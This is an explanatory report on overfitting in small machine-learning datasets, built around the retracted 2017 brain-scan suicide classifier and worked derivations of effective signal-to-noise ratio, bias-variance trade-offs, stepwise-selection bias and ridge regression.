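# Overfitting to noise when machine-learning datasets are small

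## Signal, noise and overfitting: the basic ideas

A machine-learning model is a formula or procedure whose details a computer works out from examples, so that people can apply it to new cases. Overfitting happens when the model fits quirks of those examples that will not recur, along with or instead of the pattern its makers wanted. An overfitted model does well on the data used to fit it and worse on other data. Any kind of model fitting can overfit, from drawing a line through a few points to training a neural network, and the risk is greatest when examples are few. Small datasets are common where examples are expensive to collect, as in brain imaging and psychiatry.

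### A classifier that worked on 34 people

In 2017 Marcel Just, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, and his colleagues described a classifier (a model that sorts cases into categories) for recognising suicidal thoughts from brain scans. They scanned young people with functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks blood flow in the brain, while the participants thought about 30 words. The main analysis compared 17 people who had suicidal thoughts with 17 who did not, and the classifier put 31 of the 34 (91%) in the right group. The claim made international headlines, as Retraction Watch's *High-profile paper that used AI to identify suicide risk from brain scans* (2023) recounts, and met with disbelief among neuroimaging researchers.

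Two of the doubters, Timothy Verstynen and Konrad Kording, reran the analysis with the data and code that Just's team had shared. They were suspicious of the classifier's inputs, which in the final version were only six of the 30 words and five of roughly 25 brain regions. In *Overfitting to ‘predict’ suicidal ideation*, Verstynen and Kording (2023) report that accuracy fell to 59% with all the words and the chosen regions, 65% with the chosen words and all the regions, and 41% with all the words and all the regions. On 34 people, 41% means 14 right answers where coin tosses would average 17, a gap that luck easily produces, although they describe it as well below chance.

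Just's team retracted the paper in April 2023, conceding in the notice that the method had overestimated the accuracy "because the features of the classifier were tuned to that particular dataset". The team had meanwhile been scanning a larger group, and reported the results in *Neural Representations of Death-Related Concepts Identify Conceptual Alteration of Self* (Just, Mason and colleagues, 2026). A new classifier separated 89 young adults with suicidal thoughts from 65 without at an accuracy of about 57 to 61%, according to Dolan (2026), in *How “mindreading” AI detects hidden suicidal thoughts*. That is far below the 91% reported for the 2017 classifier, although this was not a direct retest because the people and the list of words had changed. The new classifier may also be little or no better than a rule that labelled everyone in the sample suicidal, which would have been right 58%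 of the time. The comparison would be different if the researchers had corrected their score for the unequal groups.

### Signal and noise

Any dataset contains signal, which carries the pattern to be learned and recurs in new data, and noise, which is all other variation and differs from one sample to the next. *I tried a bunch of things* (Hosseini, Powell and colleagues, 2020), a study of overfitting in the analysis of brain recordings, similarly defines signal as the information an analyst wants the classifier to discover and noise as every other source of variability.

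Noise here includes not only measurement error but also real differences between people that are unrelated to the question. Suppose that, by chance, more of the 17 patients than of the 17 controls were scanned late in the day, and that activity in some brain region changes with the time of day. That region then helps to distinguish the groups in these 34 people, and nothing in the training data shows that it will not do so in the next 34. With 1,700 people in each group, scan times would be nearly balanced, but with 17 they often will not be. Because a scan yields thousands of measurements per person, a few are almost certain to match the grouping by chance. The strength of the signal relative to the noise therefore matters a great deal, and statisticians express it as a ratio of variances.

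### Overfitting, underfitting and flexibility

Overfitting means fitting the noise in the data at hand, which makes a model perform better on that data than on new data. Underfitting occurs when a model is too rigid to capture the signal, so it performs poorly on both.

A lookup table that stores each of the 34 scans in the suicide study beside the right answer will score 100% on those people, but it can only guess about a new person, whose scan matches nothing in the table. This is an extreme case of overfitting, in which the model has learned no signal. At the other extreme, a rule that ignores the scans and labels everyone healthy fits neither signal nor noise. It will score 50% on the 34 people and 50% on any new group with the same balance.

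Flexibility, the number of different patterns a model or analysis can fit, lies between these extremes. It depends partly on the number of features, the measured quantities that the model takes as inputs. A classifier that multiplies each of 34 scan measurements by its own adjustable weight and adds up the results can almost always reproduce the labels of 34 people exactly, even if the labels were assigned by coin toss. Analysts therefore look at the ratio of features to cases. In the simulations of *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size*, that ratio was a good indicator of how much a model was likely to overfit. It is still a rough guide, since some models with far more parameters than data points predict well.

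A model needs flexibility to fit a complicated signal, but the same flexibility lets it fit the noise. How flexible the model should be depends on how many cases there are to tell the two apart.

An overfitted model usually performs worse on independent data than on the data used to develop it. In contrast with the suicide study, *Generalizable brain network markers of major depressive disorder across multiple imaging sites* describes a classifier that identified patients and healthy people with 66% accuracy in both its development data and an independent dataset. That accuracy is modest, but there is no sign that noise inflated it.

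### Parameters and hyperparameters

Parameters are the values that a training algorithm sets directly from the data, such as the weights in the example above. Hyperparameters are settings that the analyst, or an automated search, chooses outside training. A common one is the strength of a penalty that keeps a model's weights small. Hosseini and colleagues use the term broadly to include the rules for discarding bad recordings, the filters that clean the signal, the choice of electrodes or brain regions, and the type of classifier.

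Overfitting can happen in both parameters and hyperparameters. It happens in parameters when the training algorithm fits the weights to noise. It happens in hyperparameters when somebody tries several settings and keeps the one that scored best, which may have done so because it suited the noise in that dataset. Hosseini and colleagues named this second process over-hyping, and *Machine learning for medical imaging* calls it "overfitting by observer". Verstynen and Kording use the term "feature hacking" when the setting is the choice of features.

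The suicide study shows what over-hyping can look like from outside. Dukart et al. (2021) changed six settings in the published code one at a time and recomputed the accuracy. One setting discarded data from the occipital cortex, at the back of the brain. Another kept only clusters of at least five voxels, the small cubes into which a scanner divides the brain, and a third kept only the 1,200 most stable features. The oddest was a manual step that copied a cluster for one control participant. Each of the six was at the value that gave the best accuracy on those 34 people, and even small changes often lowered the accuracy substantially. This is strong circumstantial evidence of over-hyping, though it doesn't establish how the original team arrived at the values. The publication and the code documentation described no search for any of them.

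A methods section normally describes the final analysis and leaves out the attempts that preceded it, so readers are unlikely to detect over-hyping. Hosseini and colleagues informally surveyed studies that classify brain data and rarely found any record of suitable precautions.

### Training, validation and test data

The basic precaution is to judge a model on data that played no part in building it. Because there are two levels of adjustment, this calls for data in three roles:

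- Training data set the parameters.
- Validation data serve to compare candidate models and choose the hyperparameters.
- Test data measure the performance of the finished model, after every choice is final.

Splitting a small dataset three ways leaves very little data in each part. K-fold cross-validation uses the data more efficiently. It splits the data into k parts, tests on each part in turn after training on the rest, and averages the k scores. When each part contains only one person, the method is called leave-one-out cross-validation. Just's team used it in 2017, training 34 times on 33 people and testing each time on the one left out.

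Cross-validation protects against overfitting of parameters, because each person is classified by a model trained without that person's data. It does not protect the hyperparameters if the analyst uses the same scores to choose them. Verstynen and Kording concluded that this is what went wrong. The team's stepwise search repeatedly added whichever input most improved accuracy. Choosing six words out of 30 this way means scoring 165 sets of words (30 + 29 + 28 + 27 + 26 + 25) on the same 34 people, before any choice of regions. Each person was left out of one round of training, but all 34 influenced which words were chosen. Verstynen and Kording had to infer part of this, because the shared code lacked the selection step. Their reconstruction of the search picked only one word, "vitality", and two regions, and reached only 32% accuracy. The retraction notice later confirmed that the features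 had been tuned to the dataset. Some researchers who tried to recognise attention deficit hyperactivity disorder from brain scans made a similar mistake, selecting features on the full dataset before cross-validating.

Two schemes close this gap. Nested cross-validation repeats all selection and tuning inside each training portion, so the part left out influences neither the parameters nor the hyperparameters. A lock box is data that the analyst sets aside before any analysis and uses once, after every choice is final.

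Researchers use the terms for these datasets inconsistently, which can make studies hard to interpret. Hosseini and colleagues reserve "test set" for the part that an analyst scores within cross-validation, and advise against using it for data set aside until the end. *Predicting recovery following stroke* uses "lock box/test set" for that final data. "Hold-out set" can mean either. "Validation" is even more ambiguous. In medical imaging, some writers use it for tuning a model and others for the final test, as *Inconsistency in the use of the term “validation”* documents, and the depression study above called its independent test data a "validation dataset". The reviewers in *Diagnostic accuracy of deep learning in medical imaging* had difficulty establishing whether some studies had used an independent test set.

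This report classifies held-out data by how they are used, whatever label a study gives them. Held-out data are any data not used to train a particular model. They are validation data if their scores influence a choice, and test data otherwise. The same part of a cross-validation can therefore play either role. According to *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models*, the statistician M. Stone was the first to clearly distinguish cross-validation for choosing a model from cross-validation for assessing it.

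### A worse model and a worse measurement

Small samples cause two problems that are easy to confuse. The first is that they make the model worse. A classifier trained on few cases fits more of the noise in them, so it makes more mistakes on new people than one trained on many cases would.

Small datasets also make a model's accuracy hard to measure, even if the model is as good as it could be. Suppose a classifier that is truly right 65% of the time is tested on 34 new people. About 19 times in 20 it will get between 17 and 27 of them right, a score of 50% to 79%, so a researcher could wrongly discard the model or greatly overestimate it. To see how uncertain the 2017 result was, Dukart et al. shuffled the labels of patients and controls at random 800 times, recomputing the accuracy each time. They put the 95% confidence interval for accuracy in that dataset at about 20%, and cite earlier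 work in which estimates became stable only with several hundred participants.

More data would reduce both harms, but anyone held out for testing can't be used for training. Cross-validation eases this conflict by using everyone for both in turn, but it adds no new information. According to *Cumulative Frameworks as a Pragmatic Alternative to Multivariable Modeling*, which deals with rare clinical events, such internal checks "cannot fully compensate for the limited information content" of a small dataset.

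Imprecise scores also affect which model gets chosen. Hosseini and colleagues point out that over-hyping gets worse as samples shrink, because scores scatter more widely around their true values. If an analyst tries 40 unrelated, useless settings and keeps the one with the highest score, that setting will typically show an accuracy of about 52% when the scores come from 3,400 people, and about 68% when they come from 34.

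## Why the signal-to-noise ratio of a fitted model falls with fewer data

Researchers often describe a small dataset as noisy. *Predicting recovery following stroke*, which used brain scans and clinical data from 758 patients, contains the remark that with small data "the effective signal-to-noise ratio is also small". The paper does not define the term. The noise in one patient's scan does not depend on how many other patients the researchers recruited, but the remark makes sense if it refers to the signal-to-noise ratio of the fitted model rather than that of the data.

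The population signal-to-noise ratio is the variance of the true pattern divided by the variance of the noise in one observation, so it is the same for 50 patients as for 50,000. The effective signal-to-noise ratio is the variance of the true pattern divided by the error variance that fitting on a finite sample adds to the model's predictions.

Suppose an outcome equals a true pattern plus noise of variance σ². Even someone who knew the pattern exactly would predict new cases with an average squared error of σ². A fitted model only estimates the pattern, so its predictions have an additional error equal to the average squared gap between the estimate and the true pattern. The two errors add because the noise in a new case is independent of the noise in the training data.

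A fitted model with an effective ratio below 1 does worse than always predicting the average. If r² is the variance of the true pattern, always predicting the average gives an error of σ² + r², while a fitted model's error is σ² plus the added error. The two are equal when the added error equals r², at an effective ratio of 1.

### The mean of n observations

The simplest model to fit is a single number. Suppose a treatment changes a measurement by μ on average, and individual patients' changes vary around μ with variance σ². We estimate μ by the mean change in n patients. If the patients' changes are independent, their variances add, so the sum of the changes has variance nσ². Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², so the estimate has variance σ²/n.

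The ratio of the effect to the standard deviation of its estimate is therefore μ/(σ/√n), or √n × μ/σ, which grows with the square root of n. Expressed as a ratio of variances, it is squared and grows in proportion to n. With μ = 0.5 and σ = 1, the population ratio μ²/σ² is 0.25 at every sample size, while the effective ratio nμ²/σ² is 1 with four patients and 25 with a hundred.

### Linear regression with p features

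Fitting a predictive model means estimating more than one number. A linear regression, for example, multiplies each of p features by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose the features are independent and standard normal (bell-shaped, with mean 0 and variance 1), and the outcome is the true weighted sum plus noise of variance σ². The variance of the true pattern, r², is then the sum of the squared true weights. To keep the algebra short, suppose also that the outcome is known to average zero.

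Least squares, the usual way to fit such a model, picks the weights that minimise the total squared error on the n training cases. On a new case, an error in a weight shifts the prediction by that error times the feature's value. The features are independent with variance 1, so the average squared shift from each weight is the square of its error, and the added squared error of the prediction is, on average, the sum of these squares over all p weights.

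With a single feature, the squared error of the weight averages σ² divided by the sum of the squared feature values in the sample. That sum averages n, but its reciprocal averages 1/(n − 2), slightly more than 1/n, because the occasional sample in which the feature hardly varies gives a very bad estimate.

With p features, least squares can learn a feature's weight only from the part of the feature that the other p − 1 do not happen to reproduce in the sample. The sum of squares of that leftover part behaves like a sum of n − p + 1 squared normal values instead of n, so its reciprocal averages 1/(n − p − 1). Each of the p weights therefore has an expected squared error of σ²/(n − p − 1), which gives, for n greater than p + 1:

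added error = σ² × p/(n − p − 1)

effective ratio = (r²/σ²) × (n − p − 1)/p

The factor r²/σ² is the population signal-to-noise ratio, which does not depend on sample size. The other factor is roughly the number of spare observations per feature, so it shrinks with the dataset. The fitted model's ratio therefore falls because its p weights are estimated from fewer cases, even though the individual cases are no noisier.

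When n is much larger than p, the added error is close to σ²p/n. *Breaking the curse of dimensionality for linear rules* (Ayme and Loureiro, 2025) recounts the known result that no method can guarantee a smaller added error than this if nothing is known about the true weights and p is at most n. Methods that assume the weights are small can do better when that assumption holds. One is ridge regression, which *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) derives as least squares with a penalty on large weights. The penalty adds some bias but reduces variance.

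### An example with 20 features

Let p = 20, r² = 0.25 and σ² = 1, so the population ratio is 0.25. The outcome has a total variance of 1.25, and a perfect model would explain 0.25/1.25, or 20%, of it. This share is called R². On new data it can be negative, which means the model predicts worse than the plain average.

| Training cases | Added error | Effective ratio | R² on training data | R² on new data |
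|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,021 | 0.02 | 12.5 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| 121 | 0.20 | 1.25 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| 41 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.60 | −0.60 |

With 1,021 cases the model comes close to the best possible R² of 0.20. With 121 it has lost most of the signal, though it still just beats the average. With 41 the error that fitting adds is four times the variance of the pattern. The effective ratio equals 1 at n = 101, so below that size the fitted model predicts worse than the plain average. (If the average also has to be estimated from the sample, for the model and for its rival, the break-even point is 102.)

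With p = 20 predictors, going from 121 cases to 41 leaves about a third of the data but only a fifth of the effective signal-to-noise ratio. The ratio is proportional to the number of cases beyond p + 1, which falls from 100 to 20. With 23 cases, only two beyond p + 1, the added error is 10, forty times the variance of the pattern.

The number of features matters as much as the number of cases. If an analyst knew beforehand that five of the 20 features carried all the signal, and fitted only those, 41 cases would give an effective signal-to-noise ratio of 1.75 instead of 0.25.

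### The fit that appears without any signal

In the table, R² on the training data rises as the sample shrinks, while R² on new data falls. An analyst looking only at the training data would think the 41-case model was the best of the three.

A linear model fitted to few data points can appear to explain much of the variation in the outcomes even when its features are pure noise. The n outcomes, with their average subtracted, form a vector in a space of n − 1 dimensions. Each feature, centered the same way, is another vector in that space, and least squares finds the combination of feature vectors closest to the outcome vector. If the p features are pure noise, their vectors point in random directions and span p of the n − 1 dimensions, so R², the share of the outcome vector's squared length that the fit captures, averages p/(n − 1).

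With 20 noise features, the expected R² on the training data is therefore 0.02 for 1,001 cases, 0.20 for 101 and 0.50 for 41. The fit is perfect when the number of features reaches one less than the number of cases. In a simulation with 100 observations in the blog post *Random thoughts on econometric models with (pure) random features*, R² reaches 1 with 99 noise features.

Individual samples vary around these averages. A theorem in *Connecting model-based and model-free approaches to linear least squares regression* (2018) implies that the chance R² follows a beta distribution, a standard distribution for proportions. With 20 features and 41 cases, 95% of samples give an R² between 0.29 and 0.71. The theorem requires the features to be random noise but assumes nothing about how the outcome arose, so the chance R² follows the same distribution even when the outcome is skewed or otherwise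 unusual.

An analyst who knows the number of features, p, and the number of cases, n, can account for the fit that comes from noise. The F-test, the usual check on a whole regression, tests whether R² is larger than p noise features would typically produce. With 20 features and 41 cases, noise features alone would produce an R² of 0.50 on average, so an observed R² of 0.50 is not evidence that the features predict the outcome.

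### What the derivation assumes

The formula for the added error is exact only under conditions that real data meet in part:

- The true relationship must be linear in the chosen features. Whatever the straight-line model misses works like extra noise and raises σ².
- The noise must be unrelated to the features and equally large for every case, though it need not be bell-shaped.
- The features must be normal. They need not be independent of one another, because correlations among them make the individual weights less certain without changing the average error of the predictions. With features of other shapes the n − p − 1 changes somewhat, but for n much larger than p the added error usually stays near σ²p/n.
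- The training cases must be independent. Ten scans of one person do not count as ten people.
- New cases must come from the same population as the training cases.

Finally, the analyst must choose the p features without looking at the outcome. Both the formula and the F-test depend on this condition, and it is the easiest one to break.

### Searching among many features

In a sample of n cases, the correlation between a noise feature and the outcome varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√n, or 0.16 when n is 41. An analyst who keeps the best of p such features selects the largest of p chance correlations.

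If a chance correlation follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1/√n, the probability that it exceeds some value t is at most e^(−nt²/2). A strong negative correlation is as useful as a positive one, so each of the p features has two ways to pass the threshold, above t or below −t. The expected number that do is at most 2p × e^(−nt²/2), which drops below 1 once t passes √(2 ln(2p)/n). The largest chance correlation is on average at most about that size, whether or not the features are correlated with each other.

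For 20 features, the bound is 0.42 with 41 cases and 0.09 with 1,021. If the signal in the worked example were spread evenly over its 20 features, each would have a true correlation of 0.10 with the outcome. With 41 cases, a useless feature can easily have a higher sample correlation than that.

Because of the logarithm, the bound grows slowly with p, rising by only 64% when the number of features goes from 20 to 10,000. Sample size matters far more. With 10,000 measurements on 34 people, the size of the 2017 suicide study, the bound is 0.76, compared with 0.08 for 3,400 people. The typical largest correlation is somewhat below the bound, but with 34 people it would still look like a real effect.

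The statistician David Freedman demonstrated what such a search does to a regression in a 1983 paper, *A note on screening regression equations*. He generated a table of 100 rows and 51 columns of independent random numbers, and used one column as the outcome and the other 50 as features, so no feature had a real relationship to the outcome. He fitted the regression first with all 50 features, then with only those that had passed a loose significance test, at the 25% level, in the first fit. A useless feature has a one-in-four chance of passing that test.

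Freedman repeated this only ten times, but Alexej (2017), in *Freedman's paradox*, reran the design 1,000 times. In the first pass, the average R² was 0.50, as the chance formula predicts, and the average p-value of the F-test was also 0.50, so the test correctly found no evidence of a relationship. Dropping features for the second pass lowered the average R² to 0.31 but made the model look much more convincing, as the average F statistic rose from 1.05 to 3.28 and the average p-value fell to 0.011, well below the customary threshold of 0.05.

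About 12 or 13 of the 50 noise features pass the screen. That many noise features picked in advance would give an R² of about 0.13 by chance, whereas an R² of 0.31 is what roughly 31 unselected noise features would give. The F-test in the second pass compares the fit with what 12 or 13 features should achieve by chance, because the regression no longer includes the 37 or so discarded ones. *Model selection bias and Freedman's paradox* (Lukacs, Burnham and Anderson, 2010) quotes Freedman's conclusion that uncritical use of standard methods, when there are many variables and the theory is weak, "will lead to models that appear to have a lot of explanatory power".

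The result does not depend on his screening method. *Example* (2015), a teaching page on stepwise regression (a procedure that adds or drops features one at a time according to their significance), also starts from 100 observations and 50 noise features. The full regression had an R² of 46% and a p-value of 0.73. The stepwise search kept two features, with a joint F statistic of 5.09, above the 3.09 needed for significance. With a looser cutoff, it kept six features, which were also significant as a group.

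Lukacs and colleagues tried a smaller version, with 40 observations and 20 noise features, and computed a 95% confidence interval for the weight of each feature that stepwise selection kept. These intervals should contain the true weight 95% of the time, but they contained it only 41.9% of the time.

In a further simulation, one of eight features had a real but weak effect, with a true weight of 0.05. When stepwise selection kept that feature, its estimated weight averaged 0.168, more than three times too large, because with 40 observations a weak feature passes the test only when noise has exaggerated its effect. The search therefore distorts real effects as well as producing false ones. The proposed remedy was to average over all 1,048,576 possible combinations of the 20 features, weighting each by how well the data supported it. This restored the intervals' coverage to about 95%. But averaging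 doesn't add information, and its estimate of the weak effect was 0.031, too small instead of too large.

L. S. Freedman, Pee and Midthune (1992), in *The Problem of Underestimating the Residual Error Variance in Forward Stepwise Regression*, put the threshold for practical concern in such a search at 0.25 variables per observation. The designs of David Freedman, a different researcher, and of Lukacs both have 0.5. The threshold applies only to error from underestimating the remaining noise, so staying below it does not rule out the other effects of searching.

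### Effective ratios in recent theory

Liu and Xia (2026), in *Benign Overfitting under Heterogeneous Input Fusion*, define a similar signal-to-noise ratio for fitted classifiers with more parameters than data points. The numerator is the square of the part of the true signal that survives in the fitted weights, and the denominator is the variance that the weights pick up from features unrelated to the outcome. Their numerator differs from the one used above because the models they study shrink the signal while fitting every training case exactly. Ordinary least squares with enough data keeps the whole signal on average, so the two definitions nearly agree in that case.

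Their formula for classification error relates the effective ratio to accuracy. If the task is to predict whether the outcome in the 20-feature example is above or below zero, a perfect model would be right 65% of the time, and classifiers with effective ratios of 12.5, 1.25 and 0.25 would be right 64%, 61% and 56% of the time. A low ratio harms classification less than regression, in which a model with a ratio of 0.25 is worse than no model. This is because a prediction that is much too large still counts as a correct classification if it has the right sign.

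Liu and Xia also point out that extra inputs can make the population problem easier while lowering the effective ratio. The same can happen under the least-squares formula. In the example with 121 cases, adding 20 more features that explain a further 0.10 of the outcome's variance improves the population ratio from 0.25 to 0.39. But the added error grows from 0.20 to 0.45, so the effective ratio falls from 1.25 to 0.78. The larger model now predicts worse than the plain average, although every feature in it may be informative.

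In Ayme and Loureiro's analysis, high dimensionality itself acts as noise. They consider noise-free measurements with more features (p) than cases (n). A model can then easily fit the training data perfectly, but the cases determine the true weights in only n directions, and the many remaining directions distort the estimates as if noise had been added to the outcome. If the signal has a fixed total variance and is equally likely to lie in any direction, linear methods such as ridge regression fail to learn at least a share 1 − (n + 2)/p of that variance. For 34 people and 10,000 features, that is 99.6%, even with a perfect scanner. To do better, these methods need the signal to be concentrated in the directions in which the features vary most.

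Neural networks, which are not linear, show a similar dependence on sample size. Huang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization*, analyse a small network whose inputs consist of a signal patch and a patch of random noise. In their setting, the difficulty of a problem depends on the sample size n multiplied by the squared signal-to-noise ratio. This product equals n times the signal strength, divided by the noise variance times the number of dimensions, which has the same form as the regression formula when n is large. When the product is small, standard training drives the error on the training data towards zero, but the network still misclassifies at least 24% of new cases. Flipping a small random share of the training labels at each step kept the network from memorising the noise, and its error on new cases became very small when the dimension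 was high enough. The population signal-to-noise ratio was the same under both training methods.

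## The bias-variance trade-off and how flexible a model should be

In the 20-feature example, the model had the right form and only its weights were uncertain, so all the error that fitting added came from chance variation in the sample. A more rigid model would vary less from one sample to the next, but it might be wrong in the same way every time. Bias is the error that stays the same across samples, and variance is the error that changes from one sample to another. Reducing one usually increases the other, and the best compromise depends on how much data there is.

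### Splitting the error into three parts

Imagine that a research team could repeat its study many times, each time recruiting n new people and fitting the same kind of model. Consider one future patient with features x. The patient's outcome is y = f(x) + noise, where f is the true pattern and the noise averages zero with variance σ². Each repetition of the study gives a different fitted model and so a different prediction g(x). Let ḡ(x) be the average of these predictions over all the repetitions. The error of a single prediction is then a sum of three parts:

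y − g(x) = [y − f(x)] + [f(x) − ḡ(x)] + [ḡ(x) − g(x)]

Squaring this and averaging gives the squares of the three parts plus some cross terms. The cross terms average zero, because the noise is independent of the training samples, the middle part is a fixed number, and the last part averages zero by the definition of ḡ(x). That leaves:

expected squared error = σ² + [f(x) − ḡ(x)]² + average of [g(x) − ḡ(x)]²

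The first term is the irreducible noise. The second is the squared bias, the squared distance between the truth and the average prediction of all those repeated studies. The third is the variance, which measures how much the prediction for this patient depends on which people happened to be in the sample. Squared bias and variance, averaged over patients, together make up the added error described in the previous section.

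Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992) set out this decomposition for neural network researchers in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*. They argued that a machine versatile enough to learn almost any pattern must be sensitive to the peculiarities of its training data, so it needs a lot of data. They wrote that "dedicated machines are harder to build but easier to train".

A real study has only one sample, so nobody can observe its bias and variance separately. Geman and colleagues therefore used artificial data. They drew 100 independent training sets of 100 cases each and compared the average prediction with the known truth.

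### Why small samples favour rigid models

Suppose the true pattern is one full period of a sine wave, and a researcher measures it at n equally spaced positions with a noise variance of 2. The wave has a variance of 0.5, so the population signal-to-noise ratio is 0.25, as in the 20-feature example. The researcher fits polynomials of several degrees by least squares, starting with a constant (degree 0) and a straight line (degree 1).

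A polynomial of degree d has d + 1 coefficients, so least squares projects the n noise values onto d + 1 of n dimensions and keeps a share (d + 1)/n of their variance. The noise variance here is 2, so the variance of the fit, averaged over the measured positions, is 2(d + 1)/n, which shrinks as n grows. The squared bias depends on how closely a polynomial of that degree can follow the wave, and more measurements don't change that. The table omits the even degrees above 0 because each follows this wave no more closely than the odd degree below it.

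| Degree | Squared bias | Added error, 10 points | Added error, 100 points | Added error, 10,000 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.20 | **0.58** | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.004 | 0.80 | **0.08** | 0.005 |
| 5 | 0.00002 | 1.20 | 0.12 | **0.001** |
| 9 | about 0 | 2.00 | 0.20 | 0.002 |

(The bias column holds for 100 points or more. With only 10, the squared bias is slightly smaller, for example 0.18 for the straight line.)

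With 10 points, the straight line predicts best, even though it is the wrong shape for a wave. The degree-9 polynomial passes through all 10 points, so its training error is zero, but it has fitted all the noise, and its added error is four times the variance of the wave.

Going from the straight line to the cubic removes 0.19 of squared bias and adds two coefficients, which increase variance by 4/n. The cubic therefore predicts better than the line above about 21 points. Going on to degree 5 removes only another 0.004 of squared bias, so it predicts better than the cubic only above about 900 points. A researcher with 100 points will predict better with the cubic, even though the extra detail that degree 5 captures is real.

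Noisier data favour a more rigid model, as smaller samples do. In one experiment, Geman and colleagues classified points as above or below a curve, using the average label of each point's k nearest neighbours in the training data. A larger k makes this method more rigid because it averages over a wider area. Two or three neighbours worked best when a point's position determined its label exactly, but the best number rose to eight or nine when the researchers blurred the boundary at random. Similarly, their neural networks did best with 15 hidden units (the network's internal processing elements) on the exact labels and with only one on the blurred labels.

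These calculations describe models with fewer parameters than data points. Beyond that limit, the error can fall again as the model grows, a pattern called double descent.

### Bias and variance in classification

The decomposition above applies to squared error, but a classifier's prediction is either right or wrong. Kohavi and Wolpert (1996), in *Bias Plus Variance Decomposition for Zero-One Loss Functions*, proposed a version for the misclassification rate in which the variance cannot be negative, as it could in earlier attempts. However, Domingos points out in *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition and its Applications* that their version can assign some bias even to the best possible classifier.

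Domingos defines bias and variance using the majority label, which is the label that classifiers trained on different samples would most often give to a case. The bias is 0 if the majority label is the best one and 1 otherwise, and the variance is the share of classifiers that disagree with the majority. Suppose a patient is certainly ill, and 60% of the classifiers label the patient ill. The bias is 0, the variance is 0.4, and the error rate is 40%. If only 40% label the patient ill, the bias is 1, the variance is still 0.4, and the error rate is 60%. Here variance reduces the error, because a classifier that disagrees with a wrong majority is right.

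According to Domingos, this helps explain why unstable methods such as decision trees can work well on very little data. Variance still raises the error on every case that the majority prediction gets right.

### Ridge regression

Choosing a lower degree removes coefficients, while ridge regression keeps them all but shrinks them, by minimising the squared error on the training data plus λ times the sum of the squared weights. The hyperparameter λ sets the strength of the penalty. At λ = 0 the method is ordinary least squares, and as λ grows the predictions approach the average of the training targets.

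The effect is easiest to follow for a single feature with true weight β. Let s be the sum of the feature's squared values in the sample, which is about n for a feature with variance 1. The least-squares estimate averages β and has variance σ²/s. Adding the penalty multiplies this estimate by s/(s + λ), which has two consequences:

squared bias = β²λ²/(s + λ)²

variance = σ²s/(s + λ)²

The derivative of the sum of squared bias and variance with respect to λ is 2s(λβ² − σ²)/(s + λ)³. It is negative at λ = 0, so a small enough penalty always helps. It becomes positive once λ exceeds σ²/β², so that value is the best penalty for one feature.

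With p features whose squared weights add up to r², the average squared weight is r²/p, which suggests a best penalty of

λ = σ²p/r²

Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020) proved in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* that this is exactly right when the features are isotropic (independent, with equal variance) and normally distributed, for any true weights and at every sample size. The best λ stays constant while s grows with n, so the penalty matters less as the dataset grows.

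For the 20-feature example, with r² = 0.25 and σ² = 1, the best ridge penalty is 80. The ridge column below uses the large-sample formula from *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019). Correcting for the finite sample changes the values by less than 0.001.

| Training cases | Approximate share of each weight kept | Added error, least squares | Added error, best ridge |
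|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 34% | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| 121 | 60% | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 1,021 | 93% | 0.020 | 0.018 |

With 41 cases, always predicting the average would give an added error of 0.25. Ridge regression has a lower added error of 0.174, of which 0.127 is squared bias and 0.047 is variance. Compared with least squares, it raises the effective signal-to-noise ratio from 0.25 to 1.4 and R² on new data from −0.60 to 0.06, though a perfect model would reach an R² of 0.20. With 1,021 cases, the ridge penalty makes little difference.

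Nakkiran and colleagues also showed that, in this setting, more data never raises the expected error of ridge regression with the best penalty, although it can when there is no penalty. They constructed a counterexample for another setting, where the features were not normally distributed and the noise varied from case to case.

### Early stopping

Training algorithms for neural networks usually start from small weights and adjust them step by step to reduce the error on the training data. Stopping before the error reaches its minimum leaves the weights closer to their small starting values, which has much the same effect as a penalty on large weights.

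In linear regression, early stopping closely resembles ridge regression. If training starts at zero and moves continuously downhill for a time t, a weight reaches a fraction 1 − e^(−st) of its least-squares value. Under ridge regression the fraction is s/(s + λ). Setting t = 1/λ makes the two fractions similar. With s = 41 and λ = 80, early stopping keeps 40% of the least-squares weight and ridge regression keeps 34%. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (2018) compares the errors of the two methods when both n and p are large.

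Geman and colleagues trained a network with four hidden units to recognise handwritten digits from 200 examples, flipping a random 20% of the pixels to make the task harder. As training went on, bias fell and variance rose. The total error was lowest after about 100 steps, although the fit to the training examples kept improving.

They found this minimum by measuring the error on 600 digits kept out of training, three times as many as each network trained on. A small study doesn't have that much data to spare, and the same problem affects ridge regression.

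### Choosing the penalty from a small sample

The best penalty depends on r² and σ², which researchers don't know and must estimate from the same few cases. In the example with 41 cases, pure noise features could easily produce the typical R² on the training data, so the sample can't reliably show whether there is any signal.

One can estimate r² by subtracting the estimated noise variance from the variance of the outcome. With 41 cases, this estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.27 around the true value of 0.25. It will often be negative, which implies an infinite penalty. It will about as often exceed 0.50, which implies a penalty at most about half the right size.

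A penalty at a quarter of its best value (λ = 20) gives an added error of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from predicting the average. A penalty at four times its best value (λ = 320) gives 0.21. The added error from too large a penalty can never exceed 0.25, because at worst the model predicts the average, whereas the added error from too small a penalty can approach 1.00. When the best value is uncertain, it is therefore safer to penalise too much, although this sometimes misses a real pattern, much like the trade-off between false positives and missed effects.

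The objection is a good reason not to expect ridge regression to recover a weak signal from 41 cases. But it does little to justify going back to least squares, since a penalty four times too small still removes about three quarters of the added error.

Analysts usually choose the regularization penalty by cross-validation, but its scores are also noisy when the dataset is small. Repeating cross-validation with different random splits helps somewhat. In *Beyond IID* (2026), a benchmark of models for tabular data, tuning with five rounds of five-fold cross-validation consistently led to better test results than a single eight-fold round on datasets with fewer than 500 training rows. Repetition reduces the noise from how the data are split, but not the noise from which examples are in the sample.

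### Priors learned from other data

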